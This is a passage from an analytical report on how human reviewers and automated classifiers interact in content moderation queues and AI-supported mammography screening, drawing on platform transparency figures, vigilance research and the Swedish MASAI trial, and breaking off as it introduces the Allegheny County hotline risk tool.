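This limits what blind review can achieve, because hiding the classifier's score doesn't hide how often its flags turn out to be harmless. Reviewers can learn that from the items, and many wrong flags can make them more likely to dismiss a correct one. The share r therefore depends partly on the classifier, although it seemed to be a fixed property of the reviewers when we calculated how misses add up.

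Lowering a classifier's threshold can raise the overall miss rate if the extra wrong flags lead reviewers to dismiss more harmful items. Suppose the classifier misses 10% of harmful items and reviewers dismiss 7% of the harmful items it flags, for an overall miss rate of 16.3%. A lower threshold halves the classifier's misses to 5% but adds many wrong flags to the queue. If reviewers then dismiss more than about 12% of the flagged harmful items, the overall miss rate goes up.

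A queue full of harmful items can still contain a rare target. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players in a baggage-screening game that Mitroff and Biggs studied found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The players seemed to adjust to each kind of item separately. Similarly, a reviewer whose queue is mostly insults might confirm a flag as harassment and miss that the message also describes a planned attack.

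Rarity is an even greater problem for reviewers who search unflagged conversations. In the example with a 1% wrong-flag rate, only about one unflagged item in 10,000 is harmful. This search doesn't depend on the flags, but these experiments suggest that people perform worst when targets are this rare.

### Watching and deciding

Moderators judge one item after another, unlike the observers in Mackworth's test, who watched a clock. *Wellbeing-Centered UX* (2025) puts the number of decisions at hundreds to thousands per shift, and *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* cites a figure of 600 to 800 items a day. An observer in Mackworth's test whose attention lapsed for a moment missed the signal, but a flagged conversation stays on the screen until the reviewer chooses an answer. A tired reviewer is therefore more likely to choose badly than to choose nothing. When nearly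 every flag in the queue is right, the careless answer may well be to confirm.

Reading mammograms is a better comparison, because readers also make one decision after another at their own pace. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) analysed how 360 experts read mammograms from about 1.07 million women in England. The median reading took 36 seconds, about as long as a moderator may have for a tweet.

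The experts' detection of cancer did not change over as many as 200 cases read without a break of 20 minutes or more. They became faster, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.24% by the 200th case. Most of the recalls they avoided would have been false alarms. In one arm of the study, two experts read each batch in opposite orders, and both showed the same pattern, so a difference between early and late cases can't explain it.

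Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the experts' criterion became stricter, but at a point where this reduced real detections only slightly. An earlier Norwegian study was slightly less reassuring, with correct detections falling by 5% and false alarms by 19% over the first 100 cases, though the researchers couldn't rule out that radiologists had put off the difficult cases. In airport security, screeners who could work for up to 60 minutes, with breaks when they chose, found as many simulated threats as those who worked for 20 minutes.

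These results suggest that a steep decline within the first half hour of moderation is unlikely, at least for reviewers who control their own pace. Many moderators work to strict speed targets and may not have that control.

*Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of ten trainee radiologists who worked shifts of more than ten hours. Major discrepancies between their first reading and the final one appeared in 2% of reports from the last two hours, compared with 1% earlier in the shift. An analysis of 2.9 million examinations also linked longer shifts and heavier workloads to more major discrepancies. By contrast, the online workers in *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) maintained consistent quality throughout their time on a task, but unlike employed moderators, they could stop whenever they felt tired or bored.

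There seems to be no published study that tracks moderators' accuracy over a shift. For now, ordinary tiredness late in a long day is a more plausible concern than the vigilance decrement, and the evidence for it comes from hospitals.

### Standards that shift

When targets become rare, people sometimes count more things as targets rather than fewer. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, asked people to act as members of an ethics board and judge 240 proposals for scientific studies. After 96 proposals, unethical ones became rarer for some participants. Those participants widened their idea of what was unethical and began to reject more of the ambiguous proposals.

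The same thing happened when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether dots were blue. With the dots, it happened even when participants knew that blue dots would become rarer, and even when the researchers paid them to stay consistent. When blue dots became more common, the effect reversed, and people called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue.

For moderation, this predicts the opposite of what the table shows. Reviewers would start to uphold wrong flags if their queue became mostly harmless, and to dismiss milder threats if it filled with extreme material. An operator could cause either shift overnight by changing the classifier's threshold, without changing the policy.

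Feedback may explain much of the conflict. People who learn after each judgement whether they were right soon discover that targets are rare, and become less willing to report one. People without feedback may take a long run of "no" answers as a sign that they are overlooking something. Caruso and colleagues found a larger low-prevalence effect in experiments that gave feedback after every item. In some realistic tasks without feedback, such as spotting road hazards or cancerous blood cells, people didn't shift reliably in either direction.

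Moderators rarely learn immediately whether a decision was correct, so the 58% in the table is probably much too high for them. The low-prevalence effect seems the better guide when they are searching for something, such as one sentence about a weapon in a long conversation. Levari's result may fit better when they are deciding whether a hostile joke counts as a threat, which is closer to judging an ambiguous proposal.

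The feedback that moderators do get may be lopsided. They learn from successful appeals that they upheld wrong flags, but they usually learn that they dismissed a true alarm only if something terrible happens. In one mammography experiment that Caruso and colleagues describe, feedback that exaggerated the number of misses made observers too ready to report cancer. Reviewers might react the same way after a missed threat makes the news, so an investigator who tests them then could find them far less dismissive than they were when they missed it.

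Repetition can affect moderators' beliefs as well as their standards. Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, showed 199 professional moderators, mostly in India and the Philippines, a set of headlines about COVID-19. The moderators later rated as true 48.5% of the headlines they had already seen, compared with 45.3% of new ones. In a second experiment, asking moderators to judge accuracy when they first saw the headlines removed the effect for false headlines. The effect is small and concerns belief in claims rather than tiredness. It could lead a reviewer to clear a familiar falsehood, but it would not obviously affect whether they recognise a threat.

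To measure k, the rate at which unaided reviewers wrongly condemn harmless items, an operator therefore needs a blind test with roughly the same mix of harmful and harmless items as the live queue. Reviewers may apply a different criterion when the mix is different, and the operator may then wrongly attribute the effect of the mix to the classifier's flags. A test made up only of wrong flags contains no harmful items, and one that is half harmful is closer to a laboratory experiment than to most queues. Operators can also plant known harmful items in the live queue to keep reviewers alert, although in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* such items did not improve detection over having two people screen each case.

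## Records of review queues on large platforms

A classifier determines how many items its reviewers see and how many of those are harmful. When flags arrive faster than reviewers can clear them, the operator must choose how to handle the excess, and each option produces different mistakes. Platforms rarely describe these choices, but European law requires the largest ones to publish some of the results.

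### How an overloaded queue produces errors

Suppose a service receives a million items a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier flags 10,000 items, including 900 of the harmful ones. Fifty reviewers on eight-hour shifts have 24,000 minutes in total, or 2.4 minutes per flag. At that pace they dismiss 10% of the harmful items they see and uphold 2% of the wrong flags. The service therefore misses 190 harmful items a day and acts against 182 harmless ones.

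The operator then installs a more sensitive classifier, which flags 15,000 items a day, including 950 of the harmful ones. The 50 reviewers can still clear only 10,000 a day at their usual pace, so the backlog grows by 5,000 flags a day if nothing else changes. After a week it amounts to three and a half days' work. The table shows what happens each day under six responses.

| Response | Assumption | Harmful items missed | Harmless items acted on |
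|---|---|---|---|
| Hire 25 more reviewers | Same pace and accuracy | 145 | 281 |
| Raise the threshold | 10,000 flags remain, 900 of them harmful | 190 | 182 |
| Rank flags by likely views and severity, and review the top 10,000 | These include 850 harmful items | 235 | 183 |
| Cut the time per flag to 1.6 minutes | Both of the reviewers' error rates double | 240 | 562 |
| Let flags expire after a day | A third lapse at random | 430 | 187 |
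| Remove the 5,000 highest-scoring items without review | 700 of these are harmful | 75 | 4,495 |

In the "less time" row, for example, the classifier misses 50 harmful items and the hurried reviewers dismiss 190 (20%) of the other 950, so 240 are missed in total. The reviewers also uphold 4% of the 14,050 wrong flags.

The exact numbers depend on the assumptions, but the kinds of error are fairly predictable. When load rises, using a higher threshold, ranking posts or letting them expire mostly leads to more missed harmful posts. Rushed review increases both misses and wrongful removals. Automatic removal gives the fewest misses but also takes down harmless posts. Ranking may do better than its row suggests, because the posts that reviewers never reach also have few viewers. That reasoning does not apply to private conversations with a chatbot, where the only viewer may be planning an attack.

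In this example, if the operator cuts the time per flag, the reviewers' own miss rate doubles on the day the new classifier goes live, even though no reviewer was retrained or replaced. The share of flags that are harmful also falls from 9% to about 6%, and people are less willing to confirm a flag when harmful ones are rarer. An investigator who finds that reviewers' accuracy dropped in a given week should therefore check the dates of classifier releases and threshold changes before blaming the reviewers. The log should also distinguish flags that expired from flags that a person dismissed, since both may appear as "closed, no action".

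An operator can foresee some of this. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes running new automation in a mode that only logs what it would have done, while reviewers check its accuracy. An operator could use the same trial to predict how many flags the new version will send reviewers, although Meta doesn't mention using it that way.

### How many decisions involve a person

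The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report every six months on how they moderate. TikTok removed about 104 million items in the EU in the first half of 2026, and automated systems made 94.1% of those removals without human review, according to Social Media Today's report on TikTok's figures. For those automated removals, human review could act as a barrier only on appeal.

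TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) lists 27.8 million removals in the first half of 2025, and the company's next report covered 112 million. Some of the increase comes from a change in counting. The total for the second half of 2025 included comments for the first time, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*.

Facebook's figures for the first half of 2025 are more useful because they include a breakdown. The last column below shows the number of posts Facebook restored after a complaint, divided by the number of complaints. It is approximate because some of the restored posts were the subject of complaints from earlier periods.

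| Reason for removal | Posts removed in the EU | Removed automatically | Restored, as a share of complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% | 27% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% | 55% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% | 17% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% | 12% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% | 16% |
| All reasons | 23.8 million | 81% | 35% |

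Spam accounts for more than half of the automatic removals. For violence and incitement, the category closest to the school conversation, about 607,000 of 683,000 removals were not automatic. Facebook's reviewers examine both user reports and items that its technology selects, and the company doesn't say how many of the 607,000 came from each. With that split, an investigator could see how often items reached reviewers without going through the classifier.

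Facebook reversed its decisions more often on nudity, where machines make most of them, than on bullying or threats, where people do. This may be because people are more accurate. Appeal reviewers may also be more reluctant to overrule a colleague than a machine, or mistaken nudity removals may be easier to recognise.

The share of hate speech removals made by automation alone can differ widely between platforms. X put it at only 0.25% in its 2024 report, a figure that *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites as evidence that moderating hate speech still needs people. On Facebook the share was 49%. Some of the gap could come from how each company defines an automatic removal, since a company can count a removal as a human decision even if a reviewer spent only three seconds confirming the flag.

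### Error rates that operators define

Meta measures accuracy by the share of automatic actions that it later reverses, which was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined in the first half of 2025. It also gives the rate for Facebook posts in each of the EU's 24 official languages. All 24 rates are higher than the combined rate, ranging from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with English at 10.7% and Italian at 23.1%. Using the combined rate for Facebook posts would therefore overstate the accuracy of automatic actions in every one of these languages. The combined rate is presumably lower because it covers many actions that users seldom contest.

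A reversal rate doesn't measure how often removals are wrong. Meta concedes that some mistaken removals are never reversed, and that it sometimes restores posts it was right to remove. If a user doesn't appeal, the removal counts as correct.

TikTok has changed how it defines its error rate. Its *DSA Transparency report September 2023* defined the rate as the proportion of videos and ads that the company reinstated after an appeal, and reported about 6%. The next report, *DSA Transparency report October to December 2023*, defined it as the proportion for which the company overturned the original decision, and reported 1.4%. The automated systems may have improved in those few months, but the new definition is at least as likely to explain the lower rate.

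For the first half of 2025, TikTok reported that its moderation systems were 99.2% accurate. Six months later, Social Media Today reported that TikTok had confirmed 97.6% of automated decisions as correct. If the two figures are comparable, the error rate tripled, but the second period also included comments. An error rate of 2.4% on about 105 million automatic removals means roughly 2.5 million wrongful removals in half a year.

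Max Davy, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute and former trust and safety data scientist, thinks the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to report the wrong numbers. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, he distinguishes counts of what a system did from measures that require someone to judge whether it was right, such as precision and recall. The DSA requires neither precision nor recall. In late 2024, for example, Meta's actions against nudity roughly doubled in one quarter, to 66.6 million. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. This suggests that Meta was removing more innocent material, but an outsider can't tell how much, or whether the cause was a new classifier, a new policy or a change in what people posted.

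Meta has since begun to publish a global estimate of how often its enforcement is right (*Integrity Reports, H1 2026*). That is an improvement, but the estimate is still Meta's own, and Zornetta (2026) argues that disclosures mean little unless outsiders can verify them.

Two figures in Facebook's report come close to measuring dismissed threats. When Facebook leaves a reported post up, the person who reported it can ask for another review. People did this about 1.94 million times in the first half of 2025, and Facebook then removed 190,000 posts, or about 10%. The first check had cleared these posts even though they were harmful under Facebook's own rules. The true number must be higher, because many people give up after one rejection. The figure also doesn't separate first decisions made by people from those made by software.

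Very few disputes go to an outside body. Under the DSA, users can take a platform's decision to a certified independent body. According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026), one of these bodies also accepts disputes about harmful content that a platform has left up. Facebook received 491 decisions from such bodies in the first half of 2025, and 295 of them went against it. It carried out the decision in 32% of disputes. People take only their strongest grievances that far, so the 60% reversal rate is weak evidence about ordinary decisions.

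### Fewer reviewers, and how long they have

TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024, slightly more than in late 2023 (Kroet, 2024, *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*). By the first half of 2026 it had 3,738, which was 41% fewer than two years earlier but 64 more than six months earlier. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) describes layoffs in Ireland and Spain that affected hundreds of people who moderated for TikTok and Meta. Some of the workers TikTok dismissed are contesting their dismissal, according to *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026).

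Meta's reviewer numbers later fell. Its 2025 report lists 7,932 reviewers for EU languages on Facebook and Instagram, including three for Estonian and one for Maltese. About two thirds review Spanish and Portuguese, and they also cover other parts of the world. Another 4,600 people worldwide review material, such as nudity, that doesn't require knowledge of a particular language. Social Media Today put Meta's EU moderation staff at about 7,700 in March 2026 and about 5,900 in its next report.

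Meta had moved roughly half of its human moderation requests to language models and planned to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which cites the Financial Times. Meta said in a statement that the newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more real violations (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Employees gave the Guardian a less favorable account, and one described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two thirds of their staff (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*).

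Both accounts could be true, since a model can beat the average reviewer on a test while too few people remain to review the cases it handles poorly. The models also learned partly from reviewers' past decisions on appeals, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. If those reviewers shared a misconception about a policy, the model that replaced them may repeat it, so a classifier and such a model are not obviously more independent of each other than a classifier and a human reviewer. Meta also retrains its ordinary classifiers on its reviewers' labels, so hasty reviews during a busy month could become the next month's training data.

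A smaller staff doesn't necessarily mean more work for each reviewer. TikTok's non-automatic removals fell from about 6.9 million in the second half of 2025 to 6.1 million in the first half of 2026, or from about 1,890 to 1,640 per moderator. The later figure is only 13 removals per moderator per working day. A moderator who judged 400 items a day would be removing about 3% of them. Because the removal count leaves out dismissals, appeals and other work, the workload per person could have doubled without changing the number of removals per moderator.

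Platforms disclose more about how long items wait for review than about how long reviewers spend on them. On Facebook, people review every notice of allegedly illegal content except duplicates. The median time to act in the first half of 2025 was 9.2 hours, or 8.4 hours for notices from organisations with official "trusted flagger" status. In a separate disclosure on hate speech, TikTok reported that it reviews 88.7% of user-flagged content within 24 hours, according to Social Media Today. The other 11% waits longer than a day, and a post can reach most of its audience in that time.

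Facebook's report doesn't include a quota or a time per item. At the 600 to 800 items a day in the hate speech study, a reviewer would have 36 to 48 seconds for each over an eight-hour shift without breaks. More time would help, but it wouldn't eliminate errors. When Park and colleagues asked 80 people to moderate 100 comments in a simulation, with no real queue waiting, every group was right only 75% to 80% of the time.

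### Reading human involvement from delay on Bluesky

Bluesky, which has nearly 40 million users, publishes every label from its moderation service, so researchers can time individual decisions without relying on the company's summaries. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* measured the time between post and label for 10.6 million labels on posts from 2025. It treated a delay of a few seconds as a sign that a machine had applied the label, and a delay of hours or days as a sign that a person had.

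| Label | Median delay | Delay that 5% of labels exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| Porn | 5.5 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Self-harm | 10.2 seconds | 10.3 days |
| Takedown | 8.5 hours | 13.8 days |
| Rude | 8.4 days | 52.3 days |
| Threat | 10.8 days | 58.7 days |

Delay is a weak proxy for human involvement. It is measured from the time of posting, so for a reported post it includes the time before anyone complained, the wait in the queue and the review itself. If a post was labelled a threat after 11 days, someone may have reported it on the last day and a reviewer may have handled it within hours. The report could equally have come within minutes of posting and then waited in an overloaded queue. Only the second case involves queue pressure, but both look the same in the public log.

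A label's median delay can be misleading. For the label for sexual themes in art, it was 10.8 days, but Bluesky reported that people applied none of these labels by hand in 2025. According to the company's report for the previous year, the label mostly appeared when users appealed after an automated system had mistaken their drawings for something else, so the delay probably measures how long artists took to appeal.

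Half of all takedowns came between 7.3 and 9.7 hours after the post. That range is surprisingly narrow if people were working through reports as they came in. A program that runs in batches might also produce it.

The researchers checked their reading against Bluesky's transparency report, which confirms that people apply the labels for rudeness, intolerance and threats. The agreement is reassuring, but it means that the researchers validated a method for testing a platform's account by relying on that account. *Trading nuance for scale* adds some support from another source, the EU's database of moderation decisions. It finds that automation is associated with faster enforcement and that manual decisions often take longer. This pattern holds on average, so it doesn't identify who made any one decision.

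Half of the threat labels arrived more than ten days after the post, which is too late to prevent an attack planned for the following week, whatever caused the delay. Bluesky may deal with the most serious threats sooner by taking them down, since death wishes against political leaders were prominent among the posts it removed.

The researchers also judged 1,000 labelled posts themselves. They agreed with 90% of the automatic labels but only 76% of the manual ones, and with barely half of the manual labels for rudeness. This is weak evidence that Bluesky's moderators mislabelled posts, because most of the disputed posts were replies, which the researchers read without the surrounding conversation.

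### Harmful items that never became flags

These records omit harmful items that nobody flagged. Davy compares these items to the "dark figure" in crime statistics, the crimes that victims never report. Criminologists have to estimate that figure from surveys, but a platform can sample its content at random.

Because Bluesky is open, outsiders could look for some of the missing items. The researchers took 336 unlabelled images that closely resembled posts Bluesky had labelled, and ran them through the company's public moderation code and the commercial classifier it uses. The code flagged 47. Of the other 289, the researchers found that 36 broke the rules. In 22 of these, the classifier had detected the relevant feature but scored it below the threshold, which for self-harm is 0.96. The other 14 scored highly only on features that Bluesky's rules do not use.

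Sending near misses to a reviewer would have given that person a chance to catch those 22, but it would also have lengthened the queue. It would not have helped with the other 14, because nobody had set up the software to act on those scores. A platform's removal statistics would not show any of the 36.

Meta estimates how much harmful content remains on its services. In its report for the first half of 2026, it said it would start using AI to help make this estimate. If the AI that searches for harmful posts and the AI that counts the remaining ones both miss the same kind of threat, that threat will stay online and the estimate will not rise.

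## Field comparisons in which the link was changed

A platform's routine records show what its classifier and reviewers achieve together, so it is hard to tell how much the reviewers add. Sometimes the link between the two changes while the work continues. Between 2016 and 2017, a software fault caused a child-abuse hotline in Pennsylvania to show its staff some wrong risk scores. In spring 2020, the pandemic left YouTube and Facebook with far fewer reviewers. The only planned experiment of the three was a Swedish trial that, from 2021, let software decide how many radiologists read each mammogram.

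### YouTube lets its software act alone

Normally, YouTube's software flags a video and a reviewer decides whether to remove it. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), reviewers clear millions of flagged videos every quarter. When YouTube lost most of its review capacity, it let the software remove videos that nobody had reviewed. Limiting enforcement to what the remaining staff could check would have left more harmful videos online.

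| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removals appealed | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstated, as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

The removal totals come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause*, and the appeal counts come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. Users appealed just under 3% of removals in both quarters, but their appeals succeeded twice as often in the second quarter.

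As with Meta's reversal rate, the share of appeals that users won doesn't measure how many removals were wrong. The 161,000 reinstatements are closer to a minimum for wrongful removals. YouTube had also stopped issuing strikes, its formal penalties, for most removals that no person had reviewed. This gave creators less reason to appeal, so the true number could be far higher.

YouTube attributed part of the increase in removals to people stuck at home making more videos, but wouldn't say how many more, according to IBTimes' *YouTube Escalates Automated Content Moderation, Bans Thousands Of Innocent Videos* (2020). Removals may also have been unusually low in the first quarter. A copy of a Verge report puts removals in the second quarter of 2019 at just under 9 million, which would make the rise over a year about 25%, compared with 87% since the first quarter. Still, neither more uploads nor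 a low starting point explains why appeals succeeded twice as often.

Extra appeals staff might explain a little of that increase. If YouTube counts undecided appeals in its total, faster decisions would raise the share that succeeded within the quarter. But YouTube hired the extra staff because it expected more mistakes.

The changed threshold is the most serious confounder. YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, and removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000. That quarter, software acted both on flags that a reviewer would have checked and on videos that it might not have flagged before. Because the figures combine these two changes, they can't be used to work out how often reviewers usually corrected wrong flags. They do support YouTube's claim that reviewers had been correcting a great many.

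### Facebook's removals fall

Some of Facebook's figures rose and others fell. The table counts the items that the company acted on. It combines Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020) with two announcements by Rosen, its vice-president for integrity, titled *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (2020) and *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020).

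| Category | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 | July–September 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 277,400 | 1.3 million |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram | 1.0 million | 481,000 | 1.0 million |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Facebook | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | 12.4 million |
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |

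In Facebook's *Press Call Transcript* (2020), Rosen explains why the first two categories suffered. Most reviewers soon resumed work from home, but they couldn't look at graphic images of self-injury or child abuse with their families around. The company brought a small number back to the office to review this material.

Rosen describes a second loss. When a reviewer confirms that an image breaks the rules, software finds and removes identical and similar copies, and the decision helps to train the classifier. If the software finds 20 copies of each confirmed image, ten fewer confirmations mean 210 fewer removals. Silicon Republic (2020) quotes Facebook as saying that the effect "compounds after a while". Reviewers depend on the classifier's flags, and the software depends on the reviewers' decisions. When the reviewers left, action against self-injury content on Instagram fell by almost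 four fifths, whereas an investigator who counted two barriers would have expected the software to keep working.

The fall on Instagram is better evidence than the one on Facebook, where action on self-injury content dropped from 1.7 million items to 911,000. Gizmodo (2020) pointed out that Facebook's count had already fallen to 1.7 million from 5 million at the end of 2019, before reviewers went home. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* also records a later change to the 2020 figures for this category. Instagram's count had been between about 850,000 and 1.3 million in each of the three quarters before the drop, and it returned to 1.3 million in the quarter after. The recovery fits the idea that reviewers had been the bottleneck, although Facebook was also improving its software and still had fewer reviewers than usual.

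It seems unlikely that there was less child exploitation material to remove, since the US clearing house for such cases received 106% more suspected cases in March 2020 than a year earlier. However, Facebook told its remaining reviewers to review the worst material first, such as live videos, so the harm that got through may have grown less than the counts suggest.

Facebook also lost much of its ability to notice mistakes. It often couldn't offer appeals, and it stopped estimating how much nudity and graphic violence users were seeing. It had begun to use AI to rank everything waiting for review, including posts that users had reported, so whether a reviewer saw a reported post also depended partly on AI.

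### What happens to a flag when nobody is there

The same reviewers can both prevent wrongful removals and catch harm, so the results don't show that YouTube's reviewers had mostly been doing the first and Facebook's the second. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 items, of which 600 are harmful, and reviewers judge all of them correctly. The platform removes only the 600 harmful items. If the reviewers leave and the software removes everything it flags, 400 of the 1,000 removals are wrongful. If the flagged items instead wait for a review that never happens, nothing is removed and the 600 harmful items stay up.

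The opposite outcomes depend largely on this default. YouTube set it to removal, while many decisions about self-injury content on Instagram seem to have waited for a person. On Facebook, by contrast, action against hate speech rose, and Rosen attributed most of the rise to more automation in English, Spanish, Arabic, Indonesian and Burmese. When a French journalist asked whether people had posted more hate during lockdown, Rosen replied that Facebook did not yet have a measure of how much hate speech users were seeing.

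A system's default for unreviewed flags can differ between categories, so an investigator looking into a staffing failure should find out what the system did with those flags in each category before deciding what the missing reviewers would have prevented.

### How the Swedish trial divided the reading

The Swedish Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) changed the link deliberately and at random. AI-supported screening found more cancers with 44% less reading. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) describe the design and the first 80,000 women in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*.

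Two radiologists read every image in the control group, as is usual in Europe. In the other group, software first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start, in the worklist and beside the image. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots, but the radiologists were supposed to read the image before switching the marks on. The software labelled about the top 1% "extra high risk", and the instructions were to recall those women for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

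These are the results for the AI group in the first analysis, leaving out 306 examinations that the software failed to score:

| Risk score | Women | Radiologists per image | What they saw from the software | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | Score | 6 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | Score, then marks | 30 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | Score, then marks | 208 |

If the screening had worked like a moderation queue, the radiologists would have seen only the examinations in the last row and missed 36 of the 244 cancers they found, or 15%. They had to read about 5,000 of the lowest-scoring examinations to find each cancer, but this meant that no examination was cleared on a low score alone.

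Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that, across the whole trial, the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women in the extra-high-risk group, despite the instruction. Most of the decisions not to recall were probably right. In the first analysis, the radiologists recalled 189 of 490 such women, and 136 of the 189 had cancer. The published figures don't include how many of the other 301 women later developed cancer, which one would need to know to judge those decisions.

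### More cancers found, and slightly fewer missed

In the full trial, radiologists using AI support found 338 cancers among 53,043 women, compared with 262 among 52,872 women without it. The number of false alarms was almost the same, at 772 with AI and 765 without. The higher cancer count doesn't necessarily mean that radiologists missed fewer harmful cancers, because some tumours grow too slowly to do harm before the next screening, or ever.

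Interval cancers are a better measure of misses. These are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 and 93 cases. The ratio is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed to show that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and it narrowly did. The results are compatible with a real reduction or a small increase.

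Sensitivity, the share of screen-detected and interval cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. That gain is statistically significant, but it probably overstates the benefit of AI. The two groups should have had about the same number of cancers, yet the total was about 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer surfaced afterwards. Many of the additional cancers must have been ones that would have stayed hidden for at least two years. Finding them early may still be valuable, especially as many were small and invasive. But a reviewer watching for an attack next week needs to catch what would otherwise surface soon, so the reduction of about 11 is the more relevant figure.

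### Can a dependent pair beat two independent readers?

In principle, one reader with software can miss fewer cancers than two readers without it. Suppose two readers each miss 30% of cancers, independently, and a cancer is caught if either reader notices it. Together they miss 9%. Now suppose software fails to mark 10% of cancers, and a single reader who sees its marks overlooks 2% of the marked cancers and 60% of the unmarked ones. The reader and software together miss 7.8%. The reader depends heavily on the software, but the software is accurate enough to make up for it.

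MASAI isn't a test of that proposition, because its control group did not have two independent readers. The second radiologist could see what the first had concluded, as is standard in that part of Sweden. The trial compared one kind of dependent reading with another. (Germany's programme, by contrast, requires two independent radiologists, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.)

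Lång and colleagues deliberately let the software influence the radiologists, wanting "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". The score was meant to use the prevalence effect to reduce false alarms among low-scoring images and overlooked cancers among those scored 10. In a moderation queue that mixes all its flags together, reviewers can adjust only to the average prevalence.

It isn't clear yet whether the plan worked as intended. The trial changed the number of readers, the scores and the marks all at once, so its results don't show which change helped. Lång told Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, that the team is now running the same software on the control group's images to compare how radiologists did on high- and low-scoring cases with and without seeing the score.

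In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, software replaced one of the two radiologists, and the pair found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. That is much less than MASAI's 29% increase. Hernström and colleagues suggest that giving radiologists the AI's information while they read, as MASAI did, may be part of the reason. The trials used different software, so the comparison is weak evidence for this at best.

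A British study shows that human reviewers can overrule an independent AI system's correct findings. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, took past mammograms from 50,000 women and replaced the second reader's verdict with an AI system's. Pairs of readers then settled the disagreements, and at one of the two centres they checked every recall. Before this step, the human reader or the AI had flagged 32.4% of the women who later had an interval cancer, compared with 15.4% for two human readers. After it, the figures were 8.8% with the AI and 5.9% with two human readers. The readers had overruled 93 correct recalls by the AI.

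The readers sometimes had good reason to dismiss the AI's flags. The researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 cases, and in 36 of those the AI had marked the wrong place. The readers also removed many false alarms, and the final results with AI were no worse than with two people. But when people review an AI's flags, the correct ones they are most likely to dismiss may be those for cancers that people find hardest to see.

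The software and radiologists may also miss some of the same cancers. MASAI used version 1.7 of its software. In Norwegian data, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had caught at screening, up from 87.1%, but the share stayed at about 45% for interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Some interval cancers may not be visible on a mammogram at all, in which case a second reader of the same image could not detect them.

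### A hotline with faulty scores

Staff at the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County listen to a caller's concerns and decide whether to send someone to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that predicts from administrative records how likely a child is to need the agency's help again or to be taken into care. The tool shows them a score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of removal from home is high enough, the call also gets a "mandatory" label, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

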